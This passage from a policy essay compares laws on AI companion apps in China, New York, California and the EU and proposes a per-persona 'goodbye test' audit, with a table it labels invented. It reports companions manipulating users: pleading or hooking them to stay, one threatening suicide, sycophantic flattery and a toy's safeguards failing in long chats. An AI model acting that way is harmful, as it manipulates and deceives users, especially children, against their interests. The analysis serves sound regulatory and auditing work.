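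China's rules apply most directly to how a companion responds when a user says goodbye. Its measures on humanlike interactive AI, in force since 15 July 2026, cover services that simulate a personality to provide continuing emotional interaction. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) summarises them article by article. Providers may not induce emotional dependency or use emotional manipulation to push users into unreasonable decisions that harm their interests. When a user asks to leave, the service must stop promptly and may not obstruct the exit by continuing the interaction. That wording seems to cover the "one more thing" hook. Providers also may not offer minors virtual partners or family members.

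| Law | Whom it protects | Claims to have feelings | Flattery | Pressure to stay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York S9051B | Minors | Banned | Banned | Emotional appeals banned |
| California SB 1119 | Minors | Operators must take reasonable measures against them | The same, if out of proportion | The same, for discouraging breaks |
| EU AI Act | Everyone | No specific rule | No specific rule | Banned if manipulative and significantly harmful |
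| China's measures | Everyone, with stricter rules for minors | No specific rule | Excessive catering to users banned | Obstructing exit banned |

### AI toys and company settings

None of these American laws has a separate section on AI toys, but New York's and California's probably cover most of them. New York's definition includes systems that converse through sound. California exempts stand-alone voice assistants, but only if they don't sustain a relationship and are unlikely to elicit emotional responses. A teddy bear sold as a child's friend would be unlikely to qualify for that exemption.

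China is developing separate rules for different kinds of embodiment. *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界* (段, 王 and colleagues, 2026) describes draft rules on digital virtual humans and a set of standards for humanoid robots that covers physical safety and responsibility.

Companies also decide what users can change about a persona and which users can change it. OpenAI offers ChatGPT users ready-made personalities and custom instructions, and it said in September 2025 that it would train ChatGPT not to flirt with teenagers. Character.AI lets adults write their own characters but stopped under-18s from having open-ended chats with characters in November 2025. Replika is for adults, who can choose their companion's name, looks and relationship to them. xAI added ready-made animated companions to its Grok app in July 2025. Press reports at the time said users could unlock more revealing outfits for one of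 them, Ani, by talking to it more, which makes customization a reason to keep talking.

Chinese companies have gone furthest in limiting customization. Quartz (2026) reports that ByteDance planned to remove the persona creation tool from Doubao, the country's most widely used chatbot, when the new rules took effect, and that Alibaba and Tencent made similar moves. Latham & Watkins do not list a ban on customization among the rules, so the companies may have judged it safer to remove the tool than to police what people made with it.

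### Telling users that they are talking to an AI

Disclosure is easy to defend because it corrects a serious mistake and imposes little burden. It matters most where a companion could pass for a person, and Character.AI's typing indicators and pauses might help its companions do so.

Most people who use companion apps already know that the companion is software, so reminding them may not help much. The Character.AI user whose companion threatened to kill himself knew this and was still frightened.

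The Business Council of New York State opposed S9051B and wanted the state to give its existing companion law time to work. Its memo, *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*, points out that this law already requires notifications and safeguards. That is a fair argument about how often to change the law, but telling users what a companion is is unlikely to stop it from manipulating them.

A notice about the company's motives might work better, since a similar warning made a chatbot less persuasive in Orchinik and Rand's political experiments. In a companion app, the notice could say that the company earns more when users stay longer. Nobody seems to have tested such a notice on companion users.

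Reminders are mostly an annoyance for people who value their companions. A reminder every two hours, which China requires for users who show signs of dependence, could spoil a story that an adult knows is fiction. A notice at the start and another in the settings would bother them less.

### Limits on humanlike or cute features

The evidence doesn't support banning faces, lifelike voices or big eyes. In Xu and colleagues' analysis, appearance affected trust less than any other cue, and humanlike features made no difference to how much real money people entrusted to a chatbot. Reactions to these features also seem to vary between countries. The Kumma teddy bear gave very different answers after a year, so a rule against cute designs would not have addressed the problem.

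There is some evidence on the other side. Pooled studies of robots found a moderate increase in trust and a small effect on behaviour, and one Kindroid user said that its moving faces drew him back. This justifies more research, but not taking avatars away from adults who find a blank text box cold or dull.

Limits on what a companion claims about itself have better support, because the jelly-bean robot was more persuasive when it claimed to have feelings than when it cited its vision system. But people who attributed more feeling to ChatGPT took its advice slightly less often. New York's rule is also very broad. It covers fictional characters, so a chatbot that played a human pirate for a ten-year-old would seem to break the law. *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026) quotes Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, who asks "where ordinary conversational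 responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins".

Child-safety advocates accept this breadth. Common Sense Media's *Prohibition on Unsafe Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026) supports the law because it stops companies from simulating companionship with children through personification and emotional engagement. Researchers can't easily expose lonely children to manipulative companions to measure the harm, so lawmakers who wait for strong evidence might wait a long time. Delaying a necessary ban could be much worse for children than imposing an unnecessary one, which would take away some enjoyable games.

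This is a good argument for limiting companions' claims of love or friendship when they talk to children. It is a weaker argument for limiting the pirate persona, since a child who asks for a pirate knows it is a game. A rule that exempted role-play the child requests, provided the companion drops the role when asked whether it is real, would keep most of the protection.

In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, Ambrose (2026) makes the opposing case, writing for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank. She argues that lawmakers are reusing methods that failed on social media, such as age checks, content restrictions and vague definitions of harm. She prefers parental controls, an optional setting that signals to apps that a device belongs to a child, and narrow safeguards against documented harms.

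Ambrose is right that broad rules for children also affect adults. In New York, an operator may offer the restricted features only after using an approved method to determine that the user isn't a known minor. Popular AI (2026) observes in *New York’s AI chatbot law could change how adults use AI, too* that adults may therefore have to prove their age to keep an affectionate companion. But parental controls have limits too, because parents can't turn off manipulation they don't know about, and transcripts and alerts were unreliable in the toy tests.

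### Limits on what users may customize

The main evidence for limiting customization is the finding that even a little control makes people more willing to rely on a system. A company could exploit this by offering many cosmetic settings while keeping control of everything important.

No one has shown that designing their own companion makes users worse at spotting manipulation. Some people also use customization to protect themselves, by asking an AI to challenge them more or check its answers, and a ban would prevent this.

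China's experience suggests that removing customization tools would affect more than romantic companions. The tools that Doubao and its rivals provided could make a study tutor as well as a romantic partner, and the rules exempt education. Users who had spent months on a character would suddenly lose it, and some might grieve, as Replika users did when they lost a single feature.

Limiting what customization can override would make more sense. Users should be able to make a companion sarcastic, shy or romantic, but no setting should switch off crisis support or make it harder to leave. Companies could also let users decide things like whether the companion messages them first, remembers personal details or disagrees with them, which would give them more control than choosing its hairstyle.

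Roles such as therapist or lawyer need stricter rules because they imply competence, which affects trust far more than warmth does. Under these rules, some users will lose a persona they found helpful, perhaps including the psychologist that one participant in an earlier study created. A company could keep the persona's way of listening and remove the claim that it is qualified.

### Bans on manipulative conduct, whatever the persona

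Regulators can ban manipulative conduct without first settling how persona affects whether users notice it. A ban would protect users who don't notice a tactic as well as those who recognise it and give in anyway. It would also address any effect a warm persona has on how often a model manipulates people. Companies can comply, since Flourish produced no manipulative farewells while other apps produced many.

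Manipulation is hard to define. People say "You're leaving already?" to friends every day, and even the human coders in the DISARM study agreed only moderately about which tactics a chatbot had used. A company facing penalties might remove all affection from its companions, which would hurt the users who value them most.

A threshold of significant harm, like the EU's, avoids punishing trivial remarks but misses small effects that add up. In the farewell experiment, the hook kept people 82 seconds longer than a neutral goodbye. If it did that once a day for a year, it would take about eight hours of a user's time. This is a rough upper guess, since real users might learn to ignore the hook. But a regulator who looked at one conversation would see only the 82 seconds.

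Rules about particular acts would be easier to apply. China's rule on exits is a good model because a regulator can observe whether the service lets the user leave. California's rule against discouraging breaks is similar, although it protects only children. Both rules would allow a companion to say a warm goodbye, such as "I enjoyed this, sleep well".

Flattery is harder to regulate. Ambrose lists scapegoating sycophancy among the mistakes to avoid, and New York's wording shows why someone might worry. According to Popular AI, an earlier draft covered flattery that took priority over the user's safety, but the final law covers any flattery and doesn't define it. Under that wording, even "That's a smart question" could be illegal. California's test, whether praise is disproportionate to the context, fits the evidence better. Companies can meet it without making their models cold, as Pulipaka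 and colleagues' warm but firm prompt showed. Sycophancy also deserves more attention than the word "scapegoat" suggests, because users seldom notice it.

Defenders of adult choice also object that an adult may want a companion who begs them to stay, just as some people enjoy sad films, and that the state has no obvious reason to stop them. 辛 (2026), in *价值嵌入与程序防御*, describes the American approach as leaving artificial intimacy to the user's choice and intervening mainly in extreme cases such as suicide, whereas China treats users as vulnerable and protects them more actively. New York's new law moves closer to the Chinese approach, at least for minors.

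For adults, companion apps can meet both concerns if they disable pleas to stay by default and let users enable them through a clearly worded setting. Writing "clingy" in a character description shouldn't count as enabling them, because the user may have been thinking only of the story. Even with the setting on, the companion should accept a second goodbye. Most of the people who kept writing to Jessie were already repeating their goodbyes, and presumably few of them wanted to say goodbye a third time.

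### Warnings and audits for each persona

Warnings could be specific to a persona. A character's page might include a warning that the character often asks people to stay, or the app might show a notice when the character does so. Ambrose advises against relying on warning labels, and the shopping experiment supports her advice. But well-timed warnings, such as those from the barking dog and DISARM, have done better.

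A label on a character's page is more like the shopping label, so it would probably do little on its own. A notice shown at the moment of the plea has better support but more drawbacks. It interrupts an intimate conversation, someone has to monitor private chats to trigger it, and false alarms could make users suspicious of sincere kindness. The company would also be warning users against its own product, so it has a reason to make the notice easy to ignore.

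Audits require no action from users. California will require independent child safety audits from 2029, but the law lets operators use one audit for a set of "comparable" chatbots without defining "comparable". If two characters run on the same model, a company might call them comparable even though one is a cheerful tutor and the other a jealous boyfriend. Kirk and colleagues made one model far more sycophantic by steering it towards warmth, so two characters that share a model may behave differently.

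Operators with less than $500 million in yearly revenue are exempt from the audits until 2032. That probably excludes many dedicated companion apps, where the farewell audit found most of the problems. After the first audit, operators must repeat it every two years, or sooner if their own risk assessment shows that an update has increased the risk to children. OpenAI's tests didn't catch the sycophantic GPT-4o update before release, so a company's own assessment is an unreliable way to trigger an early audit.

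### Running the goodbye test on every persona

De Freitas and colleagues tested whole apps, but an auditor could adapt their test to individual personas. The auditor would run the same conversations on every preset persona and on the underlying model with no persona. The comparison could show whether a coercive reply came from the character or from the company's design.

The auditor would first write 200 conversations that end in a goodbye. In some, the user would give a reason for leaving, such as being late for work, and in others the user would just say goodnight. Some conversations should last an hour, because Kumma's safeguards against explicit content failed only in longer ones. A simulated user would hold the same conversations with each persona, adapting its wording where necessary, and then say goodbye a second time.

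Two coders would read the replies without seeing the character's name, picture or description. They would mainly judge whether each reply accepts that the user is leaving, because coders can agree on that more easily than on whether it is manipulative. They could then record the tactic and its severity, so that "You're leaving already?" isn't rated the same as grabbing someone by the arm.

With 200 replies per persona, the audit would have about an 80% chance of detecting a difference between a persona that resists 10% of goodbyes and one that resists 20%. If a persona resisted none of the 200, its true rate in such conversations would probably be below 1.5%. Twenty presets would produce 4,000 first replies. At 20 seconds per reply, the two coders would need about 44 hours in total to each read every reply, a modest burden even for a small company.

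The invented results below show why the version with no persona matters.

| Version tested | Goodbyes resisted in app A | Goodbyes resisted in app B |
|---|---|---|
| No persona | 4% | 30% |
| Cheerful preset | 5% | 31% |
| Devoted preset | 31% | 33% |
| Sample of user-made characters | 22% | 32% |

App A should rewrite its devoted preset and change how it handles users' characters. App B's problem is in the model or in the company's hidden instructions, so changing its personas would achieve almost nothing. An auditor who treated app A's presets as comparable and tested only the cheerful one would pass the app.

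User-made characters are harder to audit because Character.AI alone has more than eighteen million. The auditor could draw a random sample, weighted by how long people talk to each character, to show what users typically encounter. The auditor should also write pairs of characters that differ by only one word, such as "possessive", to measure how far the app lets a description override its rules on leaving.

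Testing a sample can't show that every character is safe. If 300 characters were picked at random, each with an equal chance, and none gave a coercive reply, probably fewer than 1% of all characters would give one in the same test. But 1% of eighteen million is 180,000, so companies would still need a way for users to report bad characters. Companies might train a model to pass the published test, so the auditor should change the test's wording each time and repeat the audit after every major update.

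This audit would measure how personas behave but not whether users notice manipulation. For the most popular personas, a regulator could add a panel of adult users. They would see the same replies either as plain text or with the character's face and voice, mixed with affectionate replies that don't pressure the user to stay. They would then mark the replies they found manipulative. If the face made them worse at telling the two kinds of reply apart (a lower sensitivity, or d′), regulators would have direct evidence for limiting faces, which they now lack. If it only made them more reluctant to call a reply manipulative (a higher c), a notice shown when the character pleads with the user to stay might be enough.
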